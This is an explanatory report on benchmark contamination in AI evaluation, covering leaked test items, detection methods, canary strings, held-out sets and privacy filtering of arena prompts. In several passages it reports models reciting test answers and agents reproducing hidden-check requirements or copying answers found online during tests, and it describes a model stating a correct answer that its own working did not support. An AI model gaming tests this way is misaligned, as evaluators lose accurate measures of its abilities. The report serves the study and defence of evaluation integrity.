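The two studies are compatible. Singh and colleagues required a similarity above 0.95 and compared one month with the next. Arena used a looser rule and searched all earlier days, so it would be expected to find more repeats.

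Arena traced most of the repeats to a few habits:

- Greetings such as "hi" made up 2.1% of the data.
- Users tried well-known trick questions on new models, such as how many r's are in "strawberry". These were especially common in the week of an update to GPT-4o in August 2024.
- Some users sent the same prompt several times in a day to see how different models answered.

Many of these repeats would do little for a developer's rank, since Arena removes very common prompts before it calculates the scores.

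When the study includes repeats from the same day, it inconsistently gives 65% as both the share of prompts that people had sent before and the share that were new. The share of new prompts fits the other results better. Since the study, Arena has added follow-up rounds and started turning some ordinary chats into battles. Both changes could affect the share of new prompts, but Arena doesn't appear to have updated the study in 2026.

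Even new prompts can be fairly predictable. Singh and colleagues cite a count of questions in the 33K set, which included dozens about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

The mix of prompts does change over longer periods. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 8.8% a year later and 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese prompts reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site opened a Chinese ranking, and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. A developer with only 2023 data would have been poorly prepared for either change. Old battles probably lose much of their value within a year or two, but no one seems to have measured directly how fast. Researchers could measure this by training copies of one model on battles from different months and entering all the copies in the same live arena.

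### Models that recite the test

Unlike a fixed prompt set, an arena gets some protection from contamination because it receives new prompts. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported severe contamination in Baidu's public base model ERNIE-5.5-Flash.

The researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and one question from a test, then let each model keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test with the correct answers, none of which was in the input. One copied solution kept a spelling mistake from the original. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options or context, and the reference answer.

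| | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), leaked | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| OpenBookQA (school science), leaked | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K (school maths), leaked | 80.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| GPQA (specialist science), leaked | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score on 20 tests | 85.2 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 79.9 |
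| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 68.6 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 78.6 |

Marking every leaked item wrong moved ERNIE from first place to last. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points and Tencent's only 1.3, so their good results depend very little on any items they could recite.

The adjusted scores understate ability, because a model might have solved some leaked questions anyway. ERNIE's adjusted score on OpenBookQA is 14.2%, below the 25% that guessing among four options would give. The strict matching rule can also miss leaks. HumanEval+ uses the same programming problems as HumanEval with more thorough checks, yet only 6.1% of it counted as leaked in ERNIE, presumably because its reference solutions are worded differently.

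*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that hard questions written by specialists are less likely to leak because they circulate less widely than easy ones. The results partly support this. GPQA, a specialist set, leaked less into ERNIE's training data than the three easier tests in the table, but a third of it still leaked. Expert authorship therefore gives limited protection once the questions are public. How the questions got into ERNIE's training data is unknown.

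The same study looked for leaks in AI agents, which work through a task in several steps. Many tests for agents use hidden checks to decide whether the work passes. The researchers ran Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. In nine of them, its output included requirements that appeared only in the hidden checks, compared with one for the earlier Kimi K3. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the output included such requirements in 34 of 66 tasks for the newer model and six for the older one.

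One task asked for harmony in the style of Bach, and the model gave the vocal ranges that the hidden check used. However, the model could have known these ranges without having seen the check, because music textbooks give fairly standard ranges for the four voices. The large difference between the two Kimi models is better evidence, as is an earlier finding, cited in the study, that Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after researchers changed the task to contradict it.

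Published grading criteria could leak in a similar way. A model trained on the ResearchRubrics criteria might cover points that aren't in the prompt, and an AI grader would give it credit for them.

The researchers also compared scores on 89 programming tasks with scores on altered versions of the same tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Familiarity with the originals may explain the drop, but the altered tasks may also be harder. Results from a model released before the original tasks would help to separate these explanations.

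### How detection methods work and where they fail

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour. The table lists the main methods.

| Method | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap search | Looks for the same run of words in the test and the training data | Needs the training data and misses rewording |
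| Probability test | Checks whether the model finds the test's text unusually easy to predict | Needs the model's word probabilities, and normal values differ between models |
| Order test | Checks whether the model finds the published order of questions more likely than a shuffled one | Misses questions that the model saw in another order |
| Completion | Gives part of a question and sees whether the model writes the rest | Misses rewording |
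| Recognition | Asks the model to pick the original text from altered versions | A capable model may work out which is the original |
| Context test | Adds other items from the test to the input and measures the change in the model's confidence | Also reacts to training on similar data |
| Rewritten questions | Compares scores on the original and new wording | Misses knowledge that carries over to the new wording |
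| New questions | Compares scores on the test and on a new set of similar difficulty | The new set may be harder or easier |

Several of these methods are unreliable when models train on reworded questions. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) gave models 40% of a question and asked for the rest. This detected training on the original questions but worked badly for paraphrases. *DVD* (2026) found that models trained only on altered versions of test questions still scored much higher, and that common detectors failed or gave unstable results.

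Probability tests can be unreliable even for exact copies. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that their calibration can vary with the model family and with how a model splits text into tokens. A survey cited by Opoku and Banahene found that such methods can do no better than guessing on data from a model's main training phase.

Recognition tests may become less useful as models improve. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether recent models reason too well for such tests to show what they have memorised, and whether safeguards stop them from repeating it.

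The context test measures how adding examples to the prompt changes a model's confidence. Extra examples usually make a model more confident on a test it hasn't seen, but can make it less confident on one it has memorised. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the method almost perfectly separates datasets that models had trained on from those they hadn't. The method also detects training on synthetic data that resembles a test, so a positive result may come from training on similar data rather than on the test itself.

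Measuring how much contamination raised a score is harder still. A simple approach compares accuracy on the questions a model seems to recognise with accuracy on the others. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that easy questions tend to be short and to recur online, so the model would probably do better on them even without contamination. It proposes comparing recognised and unrecognised questions of equal difficulty, with difficulty judged by how well older or verifiably clean models answer them.

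### What rewritten questions can miss

Researchers have tested models on new and rewritten school maths questions for several years. GSM1k is a 2024 set of new problems that match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some model families scored up to 8% lower on it than on GSM8K, while others showed almost no drop.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, rewrote 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from ARC twice each, keeping the facts, numbers and answer. They tested five open models with up to about 7 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the models scored between 2.5 points lower and 4.5 points higher on the published wording than on the rewrites. On ARC, the range was 0.8 points lower to 3.2 higher. None of these differences met the researchers' standard for a sign of contamination.

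Rewriting can change a question's difficulty, so the researchers also rewrote private questions that no model could have seen and used the results as a baseline. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, another team found that even models that had not been trained on the test questions scored about 21 points lower when the questions were reworded.

These ten results, two for each model, don't rule out contamination, because with samples of this size the researchers' rule would have caught a ten-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits. To test what an audit would miss, they also deliberately contaminated four small models by training them on the published wording of 100 GSM8K questions. They compared the change in accuracy on those questions with the change on 100 questions left out of the training.

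Accuracy rose by an average of 25 points on questions in their leaked wording and by 19 points on rewritten versions that the models had never seen. An audit comparing the two would detect only the 6-point difference and miss about three quarters of the gain, though the margin of error on that share runs from half to all. One model, StableLM, gained slightly more on the rewritten questions, so the audit would not have detected a leak.

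Rewriting the questions was even less effective at exposing contamination on ARC. Training the same StableLM model on questions and their correct answers raised its accuracy by 49 points on the leaked wording and 51 points on the rewritten questions. The rewritten versions kept the original answer options, so the model could still recognise the right one. If a model scores equally well on the old and new wording, it probably isn't relying on the exact words of the question, but it may still have learned the answers from the test.

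### Reworded copies in training data

When training data is public, researchers can search it directly for reworded copies of test questions. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of the earlier training text for examples that would teach a model to solve a test question, even if the wording was quite different.

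Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, had at least one matching program, as did 76% of a set of problems from Codeforces. The MBPP figure is less serious than it sounds, because any large collection of code will contain programs for tasks like flattening a nested list, which is one of the exercises. Harder Codeforces problems were less likely to have a match.

Standard filters caught few of these examples. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the matches for Codeforces and 0.6% of those for MBPP. The best single filter for Codeforces removed 6.5%. Many developers use a filter that deletes any text sharing 13 consecutive words or tokens with a test, as Liu and colleagues did for their preference data. This filter removed 6.1% of the Codeforces matches and 0.1% of the MBPP matches.

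The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data for the last stage of Olmo 3's training, even though the Olmo team had filtered its data. The team had reported results on that test and has since corrected the mistake, which outsiders could find only because the data was public.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of half of a test, then gave it both halves. On MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, either kind of copy raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. Training on similar text that didn't contain the same tasks made almost no difference.

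These models had been trained on a high concentration of copies, so the researchers also tested a realistic one. They estimated that about four in 10,000 training examples were reworded copies of test questions. At that rate, synthetic copies of MuSR questions raised scores on unseen MuSR questions by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. This isn't an estimate of how inflated Olmo 3's own MuSR score is, because the search found no MuSR copies in its data.

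The researchers call these gains shallow because they mostly didn't extend to related tests. The evidence that the gains are shallow is weaker, because the related test for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it, and a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up.

Filtering exact matches out of training data would therefore not be enough to protect a published prompt set, and removing the published questions would not protect unpublished ones that closely resemble them. GDPval would have the second problem if its 220 public tasks closely resembled its 1,100 private ones.

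### When contamination fades

Models can also forget test questions. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues inserted test questions into the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters (*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, 2024). Even a little contamination raised scores when models were trained on the "Chinchilla" amount of text, which makes the most efficient use of computing power for a model's size. With more than five times as much text, which is common for modern models, the effect could disappear even if each question had appeared 144 times in training. Bordt and colleagues calculate that many large models, including Llama 3 405B, have forgotten the data from the start of their training.

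*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a newer model, OLMo-2, and also found a lot of forgetting. However, questions repeated 144 times still had a statistically significant effect at the end of training. So did the questions repeated least often, but not those in between, which suggests that some of these results are noise.

How much a model forgets of a released prompt depends on how much other text it trains on afterwards. A stray crawled copy may have little effect if the model trains on it once, early in training. The model has less time to forget contamination near the end. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared three late-stage training runs of one Qwen model by their average score on six maths and science tests.

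| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5% |
| 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six tests | 53.3% |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2% |

Copying the tests added 10.8 points, but the gains were uneven. The score on the 2025 AIME, a school maths competition, rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, while the score on another competition, AMC 2023, stayed at 77.5%. Clean training produced a better average but needed nearly 90 times as many examples.

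Developers usually train on preference data at this late stage too, so the effects of Arena votes and prompts that a developer uses deliberately are less likely to fade than the effects of copies collected in a web crawl.

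## Safeguards at release and what they cost

Once a file is public, its publisher can't control how developers train on it. The publisher can make accidental training less likely, make deliberate training easier to detect, or withhold some of the material. It can also remove text that would expose the people who wrote the prompts. None of these safeguards is complete, and several remove information that outside researchers need.

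### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker, usually containing random letters and digits, that a publisher puts in a test's files. Developers can search their training data for the marker and drop any document that contains it. Outsiders can ask a finished model for the marker. If the model produces it, it has probably trained on a document containing the marker.

The use of canary strings spread from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from 2022. Many later tests made their own canary by adding characters to BIG-bench's, according to the blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*. A developer who filters only for the original canary therefore removes those tests too.

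*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, uses a 28-character marker and checks for it in two steps. The first looks for an exact copy, ignoring capital letters and extra spaces. The second looks for near misses by sliding a 28-character window along the model's output and calculating

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn the window into the marker) / 28

One wrong character gives a similarity of 0.96. But the marker starts with the test's name and the word "canary", so only its last six characters are hard to guess. A model that got all six wrong and the rest right would still score 0.79. The match threshold has to be well above that, or the check will flag models that were never trained on the test.

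The public and private parts of the test carry the same marker. If a model reproduces the marker, this proves a private leak only if the model's developer never had access to the public files, which is hard to establish when anyone can download them. A second marker, used only in the private items, would make a private leak much easier to identify.

Not all developers filter for canaries. Anthropic reported in the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it drops documents containing the BIG-bench canary or a similar one from the Alignment Research Center, and sometimes drops associated documents too. Dave Orr of Google has confirmed that Google doesn't filter for canaries. It searches for the text of test questions instead.

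A commenter on the blog post, who claims direct knowledge of Google's Gemini models, considers this the stronger method because it also catches questions quoted without the canary. According to the post, however, Google can search only for tests it has thought of, while a canary also marks unfamiliar tests and discussions of their answers. Both points are reasonable, and a developer can use both methods, as the commenter would prefer.

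GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two models from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, reproduced the BIG-bench canary. This is unsurprising for Gemini, given Google's policy, but harder to explain for Opus 4.5 because Anthropic says it filters for that marker. A page that split the string across two lines could have passed the filter, but outsiders cannot check whether this happened.

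Reproducing a canary doesn't prove that a model trained on the test, because people also quote canaries in articles about them. Failing to reproduce it proves even less, since the model may have trained on copies without the marker. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that canaries offer no protection against a developer who wants to cheat. Such a developer could search for the marker to find the tests.

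Canaries are most useful against accidental copies that other filters miss. Besides filtering for canaries, Anthropic removed any document with at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test, so a page quoting four could stay. For longer tests, it removed a document if more than 40% of its 20-token runs matched the test. A 219-token passage contains 200 such runs, and changing every twentieth token (ten in all) would keep any of them from matching.

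Some copies of test questions still ended up in training data. One question from the AIME, a school maths competition, asks for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator in lowest terms. Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly reached 27,903/32,768, whose numerator and denominator add up to 60,671, but it wrote that they add up to 237, which is the correct answer to the question. Anthropic investigated and found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers in the training data. It now asks people to attach canaries to the tests they publish and to models' answers to them.

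A canary makes little sense on preference data that the publisher wants developers to use for training. An arena could still put one on battles it is saving for a future prompt set.

### Locked files and gated downloads

A publisher can encrypt a test and print the password beside the download link. Researchers can then open the file in seconds, but programs that collect text from web pages cannot read it. GPQA, a set of specialist science questions, is released this way. ERNIE-5.5-Flash still reproduced a third of the questions with their answers. Someone may have posted the contents after opening the file, or the developer may have used the file deliberately. Nobody seems to have measured whether encrypted tests leak less than unencrypted ones.

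Even a few readable copies are worth keeping off the web, because filtering can make them a larger share of the training data. Many developers score web text with a quality classifier, a small model that rates documents, and keep only what it rates highly. *Gaperon* tested four classifiers and found that those that produced better training data also tended to rate test questions highly. With the classifier used for OLMo 2, keeping the top 5% of documents makes a leaked question about 20 times as common in the training data.

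For example, suppose 10 documents in a million contain test questions, and the filter keeps the 50,000 documents that score in the top 5%. If all 10 are among them, the share of documents containing test questions rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000. Gaperon's own classifier did not clearly have this effect, so the problem depends on how developers build their filters.

Locked files also help against a newer kind of leak. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents that search the web during a test and find a page with the question and its answer, which they can then copy. A canary in the training data can't prevent this, because the leak happens after training. Evaluators can also block particular websites during the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes the blocklist the company used for Humanity's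 Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions.

A gated download requires people to request a file or accept its conditions before downloading it. Anthropic says its web crawler doesn't visit pages behind a password, a sign-in or a CAPTCHA (a test meant to block automated visitors), so it shouldn't collect gated files. However, Anthropic also trains on public and private datasets obtained in other ways, so an employee could still download a gated file.

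compar:IA's gate on Hugging Face is easy to avoid, because the government's data portal has none. The gate does give the team a list of people to contact, which made its survey on reuse possible.

For researchers, the main drawback of gated access is delay. Someone checking a published result may have to wait for approval, and often can't pass the file to a colleague or attach it to a paper. If the publisher stops answering requests, nobody new can check the work.

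### Licences and delays

A licence can forbid training on released data but doesn't prevent it. compar:IA's licence doesn't allow training on proprietary models' answers. About a third of the people who answered the survey by Termignon and colleagues had used the data mostly for training, but they may have trained only on prompts, votes or other models' answers, so the survey doesn't show that they broke the terms.

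A breach would be hard to prove. The publisher would need to show that a model had trained on particular answers, and the detection methods described earlier often can't do this even for well-known tests. The same proprietary models also write millions of similar answers elsewhere.

Some developers follow data licences. The Skywork team chose preference data whose licences allowed training, and NVIDIA took its answers only from models whose terms allowed commercial use. Licences therefore probably work best on companies that publish their sources or worry about lawsuits. Researchers who only want to recompute a ranking can still see all the released data.

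Delayed release withholds data until it is less useful for training. Scale's 60-day rule is the clearest example, but the length of the delay is a guess, since nobody seems to have measured how quickly arena data loses its usefulness.

Delaying the release of votes also delays checks on the rankings. Under a 60-day rule, the last votes behind Google's first place on 14 November 2024 would have come out around 13 January 2025. By then the lead had changed at least twice. Delayed votes are still useful for research into how an arena works, but they are little use to someone who wants to dispute this week's ranking.

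The delay can also be shorter for less revealing data. For example, an arena could publish only the votes each week and withhold the conversations for several months.

### Replacing old items

Evaluators can replace test questions after some time and publish the old ones, so outsiders eventually see what the test contained. Arenas get new prompts from their users without extra work, and the AIME gets new problems every year.

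Replacing questions limits how long a leaked one matters, but it makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose an evaluator replaces 100 of 500 questions with harder ones, and a model's accuracy on the new questions is 10 percentage points lower than on the old ones they replaced. Its total score falls by 2 points, though the model hasn't changed. The evaluator can correct for this by running older models on the new questions, but only while those models are still available.

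New questions also take a lot of work when experts write them. Each ResearchRubrics prompt took about 28 hours, so replacing 20 of the 101 would take roughly 560. If a new question closely resembles an old one, a model trained on the old one can have an advantage. In the MuSR experiment, training on half of a test raised scores on the other half.

### A public sample beside a held-out set

A held-out set is test material that the evaluator keeps private. If the evaluator also publishes a sample of questions, outsiders can judge what the questions are like, and the evaluator can compare a model's scores on the public and private questions. A model that scores much higher on the public questions may have been trained on them.

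The comparison works only if the two sets are large enough and equally hard. On a pass/fail test divided like GDPval, with 220 public tasks and 1,100 private ones, chance alone could produce a gap of around 7 percentage points either way for a model that passes about half of each set.

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports one such comparison, between CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and a private "remix" with new variants meant to be equally difficult. The model scored 83.2% on the original and 85.1% on the remix, according to *Section 6*, a page of outside notes on the card. If the model had relied heavily on memorised answers, it should have done worse on the remix.

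This is fairly good evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a small one. Even with 1,000 questions in each version, a gap of 1.9 points could be due to chance. Every model in the comparison scored slightly higher on the remix, so the remix may also be a little easier, which would hide some inflation in the original scores. Checking whether one model gained less than the others is more useful.

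The result also doesn't cover other tests, such as the programming tasks on which Kimi K3.1 Pro did much worse after researchers altered them.

Anthropic found that its training data contained many of the images from MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with pictures, because textbooks and homework sites use the same images. Comparable questions were hard to write, so Anthropic left the results out of the card.

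Anthropic used another method for SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software faults. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, another page of the same notes, a Claude model compared each proposed fix with the reference solution and scored it for signs of memorisation. Anthropic then left out the suspicious fixes, using stricter and looser cut-offs. Scores stayed roughly the same, and Mythos Preview stayed in front. This method needs no private questions, but outsiders have to trust a judge made by the company under test. A simple fault may also have only one sensible fix, which a model could find without having seen it.

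Private questions also require outsiders to trust the evaluator, because they can't see whether the questions are clear, whether the answer key is right or whether the evaluator changed the set after seeing the results. The evaluator can easily address the last problem by publishing a hash, a short code calculated from the file, on the day it starts testing. When it later retires the questions and releases them, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the file is the same.

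Developers can log private questions during testing, so a held-out set protects best when the evaluator can run the model on its own computers, which isn't possible for most leading models.

### Personal details in prompts

The other safeguards protect users' privacy. A visitor who wants help with a resignation letter may paste in their name, employer and reason for leaving. Before sharing any data, Arena runs automated tools such as Google's Sensitive Data Protection service. Such services look for details like names, phone numbers and card numbers, which the operator can then delete or mask. Arena hasn't said whether it removes only these details or the whole conversation.

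The filter protects users only from people who receive the data afterwards, not from the companies whose models answer the prompt.

compar:IA's process is simpler and stricter:

1. The site collects no names or email addresses and requires no account. It keeps only a short-term session code.
2. Before publication, an AI model reads each conversation and judges whether it probably contains personal or sensitive information.
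3. If it does, the team leaves out the whole conversation with its votes and reactions. This removes about 5% of conversations.
4. Anyone who finds personal details in the published data can report them through a public form, and the staff then remove the conversation by hand.

Termignon and colleagues considered masking personal details and keeping the rest of the text, but decided the risks were too great. A filter may miss some details, and the remaining text may still identify someone. Masking can also change the meaning. Suppose a user asks who won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and one model answers Marie Curie while the other names someone else. If a filter masks both names, a reader can no longer tell which answer was right.

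compar:IA has not published how often its filter makes mistakes, so the 5% figure shows how much it removes but not how well it works. The January 2026 release has nearly 400,000 paired conversations, which implies that the filter removed about 21,000. If it caught 95% of the conversations with personal details, roughly 1,100 more would still be in the public files. The report form can fix some of these, but it can't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

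The team also keeps a raw dataset on Hugging Face for research use only. If it contains the conversations that the filter rejected, only the access restriction protects the privacy of the people in them.

Removing names isn't enough to make a conversation anonymous. A user might mention being a vet, living in a town of 20,000 people and having recently moved from Denmark. A pattern-based filter would probably leave these details in because none is a name or an identifying number, but together they may fit only one person. AI agents that can search the web make it much easier to look for that person. Researchers who describe unpublished work in chats or interviews face a similar risk, because their later papers may reveal who they are.

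Codes that link records add to the problem. The user code in Arena's 33K set helps researchers find repeat voters, but it also links everything one person asked. Three conversations that are harmless on their own can identify someone when a reader knows the same person wrote them all. The session codes in the 140k set are safer for that reason.

Users also protect themselves. Because compar:IA may publish any prompt, people are often reluctant to enter confidential or work-related questions, and Termignon and colleagues think this is why professional uses are rare there. Law accounts for 3.5% of the topics and health for 3.2%. Telling users that their prompts may be published is fair to them, but it changes which prompts are collected, even before any filtering.

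### What filters remove from the evidence

Filtering can distort a dataset if it removes some topics more than others. A question about an illness is more likely to include personal details than a question about the capital of England. Suppose health makes up 3.2% of conversations, and a filter removes 20% of health conversations but only 5% of all conversations. Health then falls to 2.7% of the public file, and models good at health questions lose some of their wins. An AI filter may also make more mistakes in some languages than in others.

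compar:IA hasn't published a breakdown of what it removes. A table of rejected conversations by language and topic would let researchers correct for the difference, and large enough groups would expose nobody.

Dropping the votes along with the text of rejected conversations is also stricter than privacy requires. compar:IA could still publish the two model names and the winner for each rejected conversation that had a vote. If its leaderboard counts those votes, outsiders could then reproduce the leaderboard exactly.

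Arena removes repeated prompts for a different reason, to stop greetings and other very common prompts from having too much influence on the ranking. LMSYS explained in May 2024 that it took the most common 0.1% of prompts, about 1,000 of them, and kept at most 25 occurrences of each. If 2,000 people had typed "hello", the ranking would count only 25 of their votes. The cap removed 8.6% of all votes.

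Removing votes on repeated prompts is sensible for a ranking, since greetings reveal little about which model is better. But it causes problems when the published file leaves those votes out too. Singh and colleagues had to use Cohere's private records to measure how often users repeat prompts, because Arena had removed the duplicates from the data it released. Without the missing votes, it is also harder to study how people use the site, or to notice a group of users sending the same prompt to promote one model.

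LMSYS had already found a better solution when it published its removal script and tagged repeated prompts in its vote log instead of deleting them. The tags work without the prompt text. Arena could tag its other exclusions the same way, with a code for each reason, such as an answer that revealed the model's name or a user with an unusual voting pattern. It has some reason to keep the details of the voting-pattern check private, because people could use them to avoid detection.

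### The safeguards compared

Publishers can combine these measures. A canary and a locked file hardly inconvenience researchers, so a publisher of test prompts has little reason to omit them, even though neither stops a determined developer. Held-out sets give stronger protection but withhold much more from researchers. For votes released without text, tagging excluded rows instead of deleting them would preserve most of what filters now remove.

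| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it still allows | What it hides from researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary string | Accidental training by developers who filter for it | Deliberate training, and copies without the marker | Nothing |
| Locked file with a public password | Collection by web crawlers, and lookups during a test | Training by anyone who opens it, and reposting | Nothing, after one extra step |
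| Gated download | Collection by crawlers, and anonymous access | Training or reposting by approved users | The file, until the publisher approves them |
| Licence | Training by companies that respect the terms | Training that nobody can prove | Nothing, though it may limit reuse |
| Delayed release | Practice on the newest prompts | Learning lasting habits and tastes | Recent results, when people most want to check them |
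| Replacement of old items | Long-term gains from a leaked question | Gains from similar questions | Changes in a model's ability over time, unless old and new questions overlap |
| Held-out set with a public sample | Training on most of the exact questions | Logging during tests, and practice on the sample | Most questions and any errors in them |
| Removal of repeated prompts | Undue influence from greetings and copied prompts | Repeats below the limit | How often people repeat prompts, unless tags replace deletion |
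| Masking of personal details | Exposure of names and numbers | Identification from the remaining details | Some of the meaning of prompts and answers |
| Removal of whole conversations | Most exposure in the conversations that the filter catches | Exposure in the ones it misses | Text and votes, perhaps more in some topics and languages |
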